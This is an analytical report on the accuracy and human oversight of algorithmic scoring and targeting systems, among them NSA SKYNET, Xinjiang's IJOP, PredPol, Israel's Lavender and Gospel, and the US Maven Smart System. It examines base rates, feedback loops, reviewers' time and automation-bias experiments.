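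Developers can miss this problem if they test the model on a small sample that contains too large a share of members. In a test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the model flags 800 members and 10 non-members, so they can truthfully report a precision of 99%. The same model has a precision of 29% in the full population. A small test can't measure the false-positive rate precisely either. A model with a 1% rate has a 37% chance of flagging nobody in a test on 100 non-members, so a perfect result would hardly distinguish it from the model with a 0.1% rate. The test can also understate the false-positive rate if its non-members are mostly office workers, who are easy to tell from fighters, because the real population includes fighters' relatives, aid workers and journalists, who are harder to distinguish from fighters.

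### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced an extreme version of this problem in SKYNET, a project to find al-Qaeda couriers from Pakistani phone records. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces NSA slides from June 2012 that describe a test of the project. The analysts had phone records for seven known couriers and searched about 55 million phones for people with similar patterns of use. The software measured 80 features of each phone's use, including the number of network cells it connected to, because couriers travelled more than most people.

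The analysts held back one courier at a time, trained the model on the other six, and checked whether it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. They set the threshold so that the model caught half of the couriers. A simple method, which compared each phone with the average courier, wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones, while a random forest flagged 0.18%. When the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008%.

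Of 55 million phones, 0.18% is 99,000 and 0.008% is 4,400. Even at the lower rate, half the flags would be correct only if Pakistan had about 8,800 couriers.

The rates are also uncertain. A false-alarm rate of 0.008% in a test on 100,000 phones is only eight phones, and catching four couriers out of seven is consistent with a true recall of anything from about 18% to 90%. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes a test in which the model had already seen the ordinary phones during training. If so, the reported false-alarm rate is too low, because a random forest partly memorises its training examples and would make more mistakes on new phones. The statistician Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. The slides do not support that title's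 suggestion of killings, since they concern finding phones to monitor, not choosing people to strike.

The NSA had better evidence that the scores contained some information. Of the 100 highest-scoring phones, six were already under surveillance, 46 times as many as a random selection would contain. But this shows only that the model could give high scores to people whom analysts already found suspicious, possibly because of the same travel habits that the model used.

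Ahmed Zaidan was probably one of the highest scorers. The slides list him as an employee of Al Jazeera and give his number in a US terrorism database. A reporter who covers militants travels to the same cities as a courier and meets some of the same people. SKYNET measured how closely a phone's movements resembled a courier's, so nobody could tell from the score why the person was travelling.

### When nobody can say what a correct flag is

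Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to flag people as potentially threatening. This label is much vaguer than the NSA's flag for al-Qaeda couriers, which an investigator could in principle check. According to SecurityWeek's summary, IJOP collects data from facial-recognition cameras, devices that detect nearby wifi users, checkpoints, bank records and home visits. Human Rights Watch found that officials detained some of the people it flagged and sent them to political education camps.

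Much of what outsiders know about the triggers comes from the phone app that officials use to connect to the platform. Officials use it in a region where the authorities have subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2019) describes how researchers reverse engineered the app between January 2018 and February 2019. Many of the triggers were simple hand-written rules, with no sign of machine learning. Using an unusual amount of electricity or driving a car registered to someone else could prompt an investigation.

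*China Cables* (2019), published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, includes a leaked Chinese bulletin covering one week of June 2017 in southern Xinjiang. That week, the platform listed 24,412 people as "suspicious". Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

These figures can't be used to calculate precision, because no one could later confirm that a person was "suspicious". About two-thirds of the flags led to detention within the week, and an official could count each detention as a success, whatever the person had done. A reviewer would need to know how many of the detained people had committed or planned a violent act, and the bulletin does not give that number.

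### Checking predictions about places

Police software that scores places is easier to test, because people report crimes whether or not the software predicted them. Geolitica, formerly PredPol, used past crime reports to predict each day where particular crimes were likely. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of its 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes that people later reported. It counted a prediction as correct if the right type of crime occurred at the predicted place at any time during a shift of more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 of the predictions (under 0.5%) were correct, and for burglary the share was 0.1%.

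Most crime victims in the US don't report to the police, but precision would probably have stayed below 1% even if the true number of crimes were twice the recorded number. Geolitica's threshold for issuing predictions was clearly far too low for Plainfield, a town of 54,000. It issued about 80 predictions a day, but Plainfield never recorded more than 22 crimes of all types in a day. If each crime could match only one prediction, nearly three-quarters of the predictions would have been wrong even on the day with the most crimes, however good the model was.

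The Markup did not report how often a crime occurred at a randomly chosen place, so Geolitica may have done much better than chance and still have been useless to a patrol officer, who would have had to visit more than 200 predicted places to find one crime. The Plainfield police said they never used the predictions to direct patrols, and they dropped the software. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that the company had warned her department that the product might not work well in places with little crime.

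The test was possible because police in Plainfield were not interested in the predictions. Geolitica argued that a patrol could deter a crime the software had predicted. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that if an officer goes to the predicted place and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the officer's presence prevented the crime. The reporters therefore needed to know which places the police had visited, and only Plainfield, out of 38 departments, gave them enough data.

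### Lavender and the 37,000

Israel's Lavender system is the best-documented case of a military scoring most of a population during a war. Six Israeli intelligence officers described it to Abraham. They said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and investigated each one at length. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, including junior members it had not routinely tracked. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

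About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that 90% had links to Hamas, and the army then approved Lavender for general use. This was a better test than the NSA's because it measured precision among the people the army intended to strike. For a sample of 300, the random error would have been only about three or four percentage points. If the 90% figure held for the whole list of 37,000, Lavender would have wrongly flagged 3,700 people, or only about 0.16% of residents without links to Hamas.

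There are good reasons to doubt that the figure held. A sample measures precision at one threshold, but a senior officer told Abraham that on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, he said, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data also included civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted civil defence workers as correct flags.

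War also changes the features, because bombing and evacuation orders make people move, lose their phones and borrow their relatives'. Frequent changes of address and phone might have suggested a militant in 2021, but by the end of October 2023 they were common to a large part of Gaza's population. The officer said that most of Lavender's errors came from phones that a target had passed to a son, a brother or a stranger.

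### How long did anyone look?

The same officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was male, because Hamas's military wing has no women. He said he added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". This check would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian and denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Its denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk by Unit 8200's head of data science, who said of such a tool, "We rank the results and determine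 the threshold", although he did not name Lavender. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides may be describing different things, since the IDF's reply concerns what its directives require and the officers described what they did.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders chose to accept. The Washington Post reporting they cite partly supports them. It said that analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation. It also said that the army had cut the number of human sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one, that some poorly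 trained soldiers attacked without any confirmation, and that at certain times the only required check was that the target was male.

Review probably varied greatly between units and weeks. Twenty seconds was not a general rule, but two news organisations reported that officers checked only that the target was male, which would not take three minutes. Both relied on anonymous sources, who may overlap. Accounts also differ on how long the practice lasted. One of the officers told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, but in a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that this check was the only supervision for many months. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully test such claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

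A shortage of staff does not fully explain the brief checks. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre. If each worked an eight-hour shift every day, they could have spent 20 minutes on each of 37,000 people in about five days. In practice it would have taken longer, because they also had other work, including buildings nominated by a system called the Gospel. But commanders wanted targets faster, and the officer who described the 20-second check said that they shouted at his team for more.

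### Finding more where you look

Scores affect the data that developers use to train the next model. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 drug offences a year, and police send 60 patrols to the north and 40 to the south. If each patrol finds five offences, the police record 300 in the north and 200 in the south. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will repeat the 60–40 split every year, even though both districts have the same number of offences. If it sends extra patrols to the district with more recorded crime, the gap will widen each year. Records of burglary and other crimes that victims report are less distorted, because people report them whether or not a patrol is nearby.

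The same loop can occur with predictions about people. Chicago's police kept a list of people they considered most likely to be involved in a shooting. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police may have been using the list to look for suspects. If so, the list helped produce the arrests, and training a model on them would reinforce the list's predictions.

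Detention and killing make the feedback loop harder to break, because they remove the chance to find out whether a person's score was right. If a man commits no attack during a year in a camp, the authorities can credit the detention, even if he never planned one. Someone killed in an air strike can't show that he was a civilian. If the army records him as a militant because his score was high, the people he was in contact with are now linked to a dead militant, and their own scores may rise.

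An agency can limit the damage by collecting some evidence independently of the scores. A police force can leave a random selection of flagged places without extra patrols and compare the results with those from flagged places that get them. An intelligence service can have analysts investigate a random sample of people, both flagged and unflagged, without showing them the scores. The service would need to repeat this whenever it changed the threshold or people's habits changed. The single sample in Gaza came at the start of a war that soon displaced most of the people Lavender was scoring.

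### What users gain

The best argument for scoring is that it can find people whom analysts would never have examined. SKYNET searched for couriers who had no known link to the seven and so could not be found by following the seven's phone calls. Unit 8200's head of data science said that the Israeli tool had found commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. A fixed rule also doesn't become angry or tired, and one of the officers who spoke to Abraham trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate, but it gave no measurements. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who supports military AI, called the technology a game-changer for pace but not for quality.

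The evidence on policing is better but mixed. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) reports a trial in Los Angeles that randomly chose whether each day's patrol map came from an early version of PredPol's software or from a human analyst. Patrols that followed the software's maps were associated with a 7.4% fall in crime, while the analysts' maps had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol. An independent trial by the RAND Corporation in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in property crime, although the police did not fully carry out the programme. Los Angeles has far more crime than Plainfield, so similar software could plausibly have helped in Los Angeles and been worthless in Plainfield.

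The response to a risk score can matter more than the score itself. Newark, New Jersey, found that many aggravated assaults took place in vacant lots. Community groups turned some lots into well-lit green spaces, according to The Markup, and a housing organisation used the data to choose sites for new homes. Residents would still have the green spaces if the predictions were wrong.

### Scoring in 2025 and 2026

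Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, but police still use its approach. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive systems, 32 of them to score places and 11 to score individuals. In February 2025 the European Union banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover predictions about places, or software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts about a crime. The law exempts military and national security systems entirely.

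The EU planned to start its travel authorisation system, ETIAS, in late 2026. Visitors who don't need a visa must apply online, and software compares their age, nationality, occupation and other details with a set of risk indicators. A match sends the application to an official, who may not refuse it because of the match alone. How well this safeguard works depends on the number of matches. If 20 million people applied in a year and the indicators wrongly flagged 1% of them, officials would have 200,000 harmless applicants to clear.

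US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has moved towards combining more records. In April 2025 it gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a platform to help select people for deportation and track their cases. 404 Media's *ELITE* (2026) described another Palantir tool that shows ICE officers possible targets on a map and scores how likely each person is to live at the listed address. A score of 95 suggests that the person lives there, but an officer could easily misread it as evidence that the person is dangerous or that the government has the right to deport them.

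There is still almost no public data on the accuracy of military scoring. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, and for governments to disclose AI's role in their use of force. Armies that consider these tools essential are unlikely to accept a moratorium, but they could disclose more without exposing their sources, starting with the size of the samples they check, how often they check them and how many of the flagged people turn out to be civilians.

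## Turning data into a list of targets

A high score or a truck in a drone video becomes a target only after someone has identified it, chosen a weapon and approved the strike. The US military does much of this work in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that shows sensor data, target files and the positions of friendly forces on one map.

Project Maven, the programme behind it, began in April 2017 because US drones filmed far more than analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. Maven's first users, special operations troops in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir built a platform that showed Maven's detections alongside other data, and the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps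 began testing it for targeting in 2020. By May 2022 the corps was using it to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, 267 of them on the busiest day.

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax (*Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

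### From a sensor to a firing order

Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher parked beside a warehouse. The table shows how Maven would handle the launcher. It is based on CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), and work by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor feeds | Puts satellite images, drone video, radar and signals on one map | Choose the feeds and direct the sensors |
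| Detection | Draws a yellow box around the launcher and labels it | Accept or correct the label |
| Matching | Links the launcher to earlier images, reports and target files | Judge whether it is an enemy launcher and a lawful target |
| Ranking | Sorts possible targets by priority | Set the priorities and change the order |
| Pairing | Lists aircraft or artillery that could strike, with time, distance and fuel | Choose the unit and the weapon |
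| Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse it |
| Order | Sends the target data to the chosen unit | Fire, then assess the damage |

US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources by 2024. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until 2021, said that before such software existed, people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Analysts can now also ask questions about the data in ordinary English through a language model. So far that model has been Claude, made by Anthropic, which is in a dispute with the Pentagon.

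People may contribute least at the detection step. An Army targeter told Manson of clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). People probably contribute most at the pairing step, when the weapon is chosen and the attack is planned. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can do this reliably, and it still takes experienced staff.

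The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Staff used to move detections between such systems by hand, which was slow and allowed copying errors, but each transfer also gave another person a chance to notice a problem. There is no public figure for how many people now look at each target in wartime. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, the degree of human oversight in the 2026 Iran campaign remains unclear.

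### Gospel, Delta and Chinese systems

Israel's Gospel, which has a narrower purpose than Maven, recommends buildings and other structures to bomb, while Lavender scored people. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Gospel's algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military sites. An analyst vets each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the target bank. Aviv Kohavi, who led the IDF until January 2023, said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the May 2021 war the machine produced 100 a day, half of which the military attacked. The figure doesn't show whether the other half were wrong, unimportant or still waiting to be attacked.

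Ukraine's Delta is mainly a shared map. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the defence ministry built it with NATO partners and launched it in February 2023, and commanders use its live picture of Russian positions to decide where to attack. A separate app, Kropyva, lets a scout enter a target's coordinates and sends them to the nearest artillery battery. Volunteers developed it in 2014, and 90–95% of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use it. Neither tool needs AI to be useful, because much of the benefit comes from connecting the person who sees a target to the person who can hit it. Ukraine has since added Avengers, software that recognises vehicles in drone video. The ministry says Avengers spots about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, though that figure may include the same tank many times.

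Israel and Ukraine also work with different data. Israel had watched Gaza, a small territory, for years before 2023, so Gospel could compare new images with a long record. Ukrainian scouts and drone crews report what they have just seen, so their data is fresher but covers only a limited distance behind the front.

Outsiders know much less about Chinese systems. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military describe a concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", which would use AI to find weak points in US forces and direct strikes at them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe China's work on decision support as experimentation. Reuters reported in 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Such claims are good evidence of what China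 wants to build, but they don't reliably show what its forces can do. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so these systems have no public combat record.

### How often the software is right

The few published accuracy figures for Maven are mostly old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80% in recognising people, vehicles and types of building, a week after combat trials began in late 2017. Kraus writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Both could be true if, for example, a drone filmed 100 vehicles and the software found 80 of them but also drew boxes around 100 rocks and shadows. Its recall would be 80%, but 100 of its 180 boxes would be wrong.

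The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which DeepLearning.AI summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Maven's training data came mostly from deserts, and it did worse in other terrain. Neither percentage measures how many false alarms there were.

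How much a detector like this helps depends on how analysts use it. Suppose their mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If they check only what the software flags, they will confirm 84% of the 60% it finds, or about half of the real objects. If they and the software search the same images separately, together they will find about 94%. But the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Finding 60% of the objects in images that nobody would otherwise have opened is a large gain.

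Maven has probably improved since 2024, but there seems to be no newer public comparison with human analysts. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran Maven's computer vision until this year, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its models "meet or exceed" human performance, but gives no figure. Its director made the same claim in May 2024. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically, also without a figure. The NGA has piloted a scheme to accredit computer-vision models (DefenseScoop, 2024). Accreditation could give commanders a common standard, but outsiders would learn little from it unless the agency published the scores.

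Better detection doesn't necessarily reduce harm to civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. Although the technology is mature, US defence and intelligence organisations still rely mainly on people to analyse images, according to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (SCSP, 2026). SCSP, a think tank that favours faster adoption, considers this a strategic vulnerability.

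### Old records, decoys and poor images

A target list can contain errors even when software recognises every building correctly. The software may link a building in today's satellite image to a file that lists it as a barracks, although it became a clinic years ago. If 1% of the buildings on a list change their use each year and nobody updates the files, about 96 of every 1,000 entries will be wrong after ten years. A new image won't show the change if the building looks the same from above. A reviewer therefore needs the date of the last evidence about who uses the building, which may be much older than the latest image. RUSI says that faulty historical data appears to explain the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

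A single shared database prevents the version errors that come with separate spreadsheets, such as one headquarters striking a target that another has already moved to the no-strike list. But a wrong entry reaches every user at once, and there is no second list to check it against.

Decoys add false targets to a list. Ukraine built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers, and by August 2022 they had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, The Washington Post reported. Camouflage can keep real targets off the list. Russia put car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. Thermal and radar sensors can expose a simple decoy, because a wooden launcher has no engine heat and reflects radar differently from a steel one, so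 better decoys carry heaters and metal reflectors.

Poor images cause errors without any effort by the enemy. A model trained on sharp pictures may fail on blurred ones, and one trained on European winters may miss tanks in a desert. According to Probasco, soldiers noticed during the XVIII Airborne Corps's work with Maven that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and developers then improved it. Such failures are easy to spot in an exercise, because the organisers know where the targets are, but in combat a missed tank may leave no trace in the data. The software's confidence score is an unreliable warning because it can be high when the label is wrong.

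### Three reports from one photograph

Combining feeds can catch many of these errors if the feeds are independent. Suppose one in ten trucks of a certain shape is a rocket launcher, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report of a launcher is four times as likely when the truck really is one. Three independent reports change the odds like this:

$$\text{new odds}=\frac{1}{9}\times 4\times 4\times 4=\frac{64}{9}$$

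One report raises the chance of a launcher from 10% to 31%, and three raise it to 88%.

But all three could come from a single photograph. The software flags the truck, an analyst accepts the label and mentions a launcher in a report, and a language model summarises that report in the target file. The file now mentions a launcher three times, but if the analyst added no new evidence, the chance is still 31%. A commander who treats the entries as three independent sources will believe it is 88%.

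Public accounts don't explain how Maven handles multiple entries that come from the same source. A reviewer can check for these by tracing every entry back to the sensor or person it came from and counting the separate origins. But even separate sensors can share an error. If an informant gives the wrong address, a drone and a satellite directed there will both produce clear pictures of the wrong house.

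### What the speed figures count

The best-known figures for Maven measure staff, processing or strikes. None of them came with a measure of accuracy.

The claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000 comes from Probasco's study of Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the XVIII Airborne Corps. Probasco compares the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people with the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The study reports that the smaller cell matched the larger one's performance, but leaves out operational details because the system is in use. The corps was firing at practice targets, while the 2003 cell faced a real enemy. Army leaders also hope to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision and no time to check a colleague's.

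GZERO Media, citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS reports a similar fivefold increase in targeting speed, citing an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book. These figures measure how many targets the system can process, some of which may never be approved or struck. Checking 5,000 targets a day for 20 minutes each would require about 208 people working eight-hour shifts.

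US Central Command counted more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. Manson, interviewed in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, cautioned that AI was not necessarily the reason. CSIS says the number is ten times what was possible before Maven, but gives no earlier figure. The increase may be smaller, since the US-led coalition fired about 500 cruise missiles in addition to its air strikes on the first day of heavy bombing in Iraq in March 2003, although several missiles may have hit the same target.

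Later counts suggest that the first day was unusual. In a sworn declaration reported by Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the military had used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. If that total includes the strikes in the first-day count, then after the first day the pace fell to about 330 a day. Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The most likely explanation is that planners had prepared many of the first day's targets well before the war.

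The average also suggests that nominations were not the main limit on the campaign. If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day and US forces struck 340, the supply of aircraft, weapons and approvals probably mattered more. With that many candidates, staff could have rejected every doubtful one without running short of targets. The Pentagon has not published how many nominations they refused or why, which would show whether they did so.

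### The data that planners lack

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that access to data limits these systems more than software does. They studied how AI could help plan air strikes and resupply artillery with ammunition. Delivery companies such as UPS and FedEx already use software for similar scheduling problems, but they don't work under fire. Unlike the military, they also have a central, current record of their vehicles, stocks and staff.

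One example is a target that requires four long-range missiles of a particular type. A squadron has two available pilots and two F-35s that can each carry two of the missiles. Software can't assign them without knowing whether both pilots are qualified to use that missile. The answer may exist only in the squadron's own files, in which case someone has to call and ask. Units often treat such records as local paperwork, and some are reluctant to share them because others might misread them or find mistakes.

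Army units' ammunition reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, so connecting them to Maven would spread the errors faster unless someone also corrected them. Orders alone have not fixed the department's data sharing. A Pentagon review called for improvements 20 years ago, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered them again in January 2026. Stanley said in September that the department was still not good at connecting its supply and logistics data. Another senior official at the same conference named a different bottleneck, a shortage of computers secure enough for classified work.

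The argument about data access is strongest for information about friendly forces. The two researchers say the military already shares intelligence and surveillance data much more freely. Opening up the squadrons' files would therefore mainly speed up matching targets with aircraft and weapons. It would do little to show whether a target was correctly identified, and faster matching would leave less time to discover a mistake before the strike.

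## Reviewing what the machine recommends

Suppose software puts a building on a target list as a barracks, but the building is now a clinic. A reviewer who has ten minutes but only the software's own file will see it described only as a barracks. A reviewer who can phone someone in the neighbourhood may learn about the clinic in two minutes, but that makes no difference if only a superior can take the building off the list. A reviewer with the authority to remove it may still leave it there if commanders praise approvals and question refusals. Meaningful human review therefore requires time, authority, information from outside the software, and no penalty for refusing.

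If approving takes one click and refusing takes a ten-minute written explanation, a reviewer who is behind schedule has a reason to approve doubtful cases. Blame also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the outcomes were the same. That should make refusing safer for a reviewer's career, but in war approving can be safer. A rocket launcher that escapes may fire on friendly troops the same evening, and everyone will know who refused the strike. A reviewer who approves a strike on a clinic misidentified as a barracks may never learn of the mistake.

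### Fourteen minutes or three

Suppose 20 people, about as many as in the XVIII Airborne Corps's targeting cell, did nothing but review nominations, each on a 12-hour shift:

$$20\times 12\times 60=14{,}400\ \text{minutes a day}$$

GZERO Media reported that Maven could process 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 after. If all of them became nominations, the reviewers would have 14.4 minutes for each at the lower capacity and 2.9 minutes at the higher. This is only an illustration, since the real number of reviewers is not public and some targets may not become nominations.

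The averages don't account for breaks, handovers, second opinions or surges in work. If ten of the 20 reviewers are on duty at a time and half of a day's 1,000 nominations arrive within two hours, each nomination gets 2.4 minutes, even though the daily average is still 14.4. Some minutes are also less useful than others. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on medical software, reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift.

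Reviewers could also divide their time unevenly. With 5,000 nominations, they could spend one minute on each of the 4,500 that look simplest and almost 20 minutes on each of the other 500. This works only if the dangerous errors are among the 500, and some may not be, because a clinic that an old file lists as a military site may look like one of the simplest cases.

### Too much trust and too little

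A reviewer with enough time can still use the software's advice badly. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as when the software labels a farm truck a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm, such as when it misses a real launcher. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, rejecting a machine's advice when it is correct. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. They say the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

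*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces automation bias to individual users, the design of the software and the organisation around it. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, for example, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Organisations can also teach people to trust or distrust a system, as the US Army did when its procedures led Patriot missile crews to trust the system's automatic settings. The paper also describes the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The software was not AI, but the Post Office was readier to believe that hundreds of people had stolen from it than that the software was wrong, and staff in such an organisation learn that contradicting the machine is risky.

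### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Earlier experiments on automation bias mostly used small groups of Americans, and few involved military tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Respondents used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with partly obscured pictures and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

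After answering, respondents usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

They also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. After receiving AI advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better at judging when to rely on it.

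The curve does not establish this on its own. The advice was as likely to be right as wrong, so many of the people who changed their answers were correcting a mistake, and a rate of 16% could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness. Stronger evidence comes from the people who had done badly when practising. Among them, about half of the changes after AI advice were improvements for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. But few people were near the top of the AI background scale. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 people answered both AI knowledge questions fully correctly.

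People who were better at identifying aircraft were also less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none. If an army stops training analysts to read images because software does it, its reviewers may therefore become easier to mislead.

### Cadets and civilians

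In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could check the answer by looking carefully.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
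| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the middle two rows are shares of all rounds, which appear to include both right and wrong advice. The last row is more useful because it covers only rounds in which the advice was wrong. It also adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. When the algorithm was wrong, it misled cadets about one time in 12 and civilians more than one time in six.

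The real gap between cadets and civilians may be wider. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. Cadets probably started with the right answer more often, since they had correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the civilians.

The high figures for rejecting correct advice probably overstate algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues counted every case in which someone did not switch to the correct answer, which seems to include people who had already chosen it. If about half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, 229 rejections would be nearly nine in ten of those rounds, which is hard to believe of people who could identify most of the aircraft unaided. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The similar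 rates are therefore weak evidence that the two groups were equally averse to AI.

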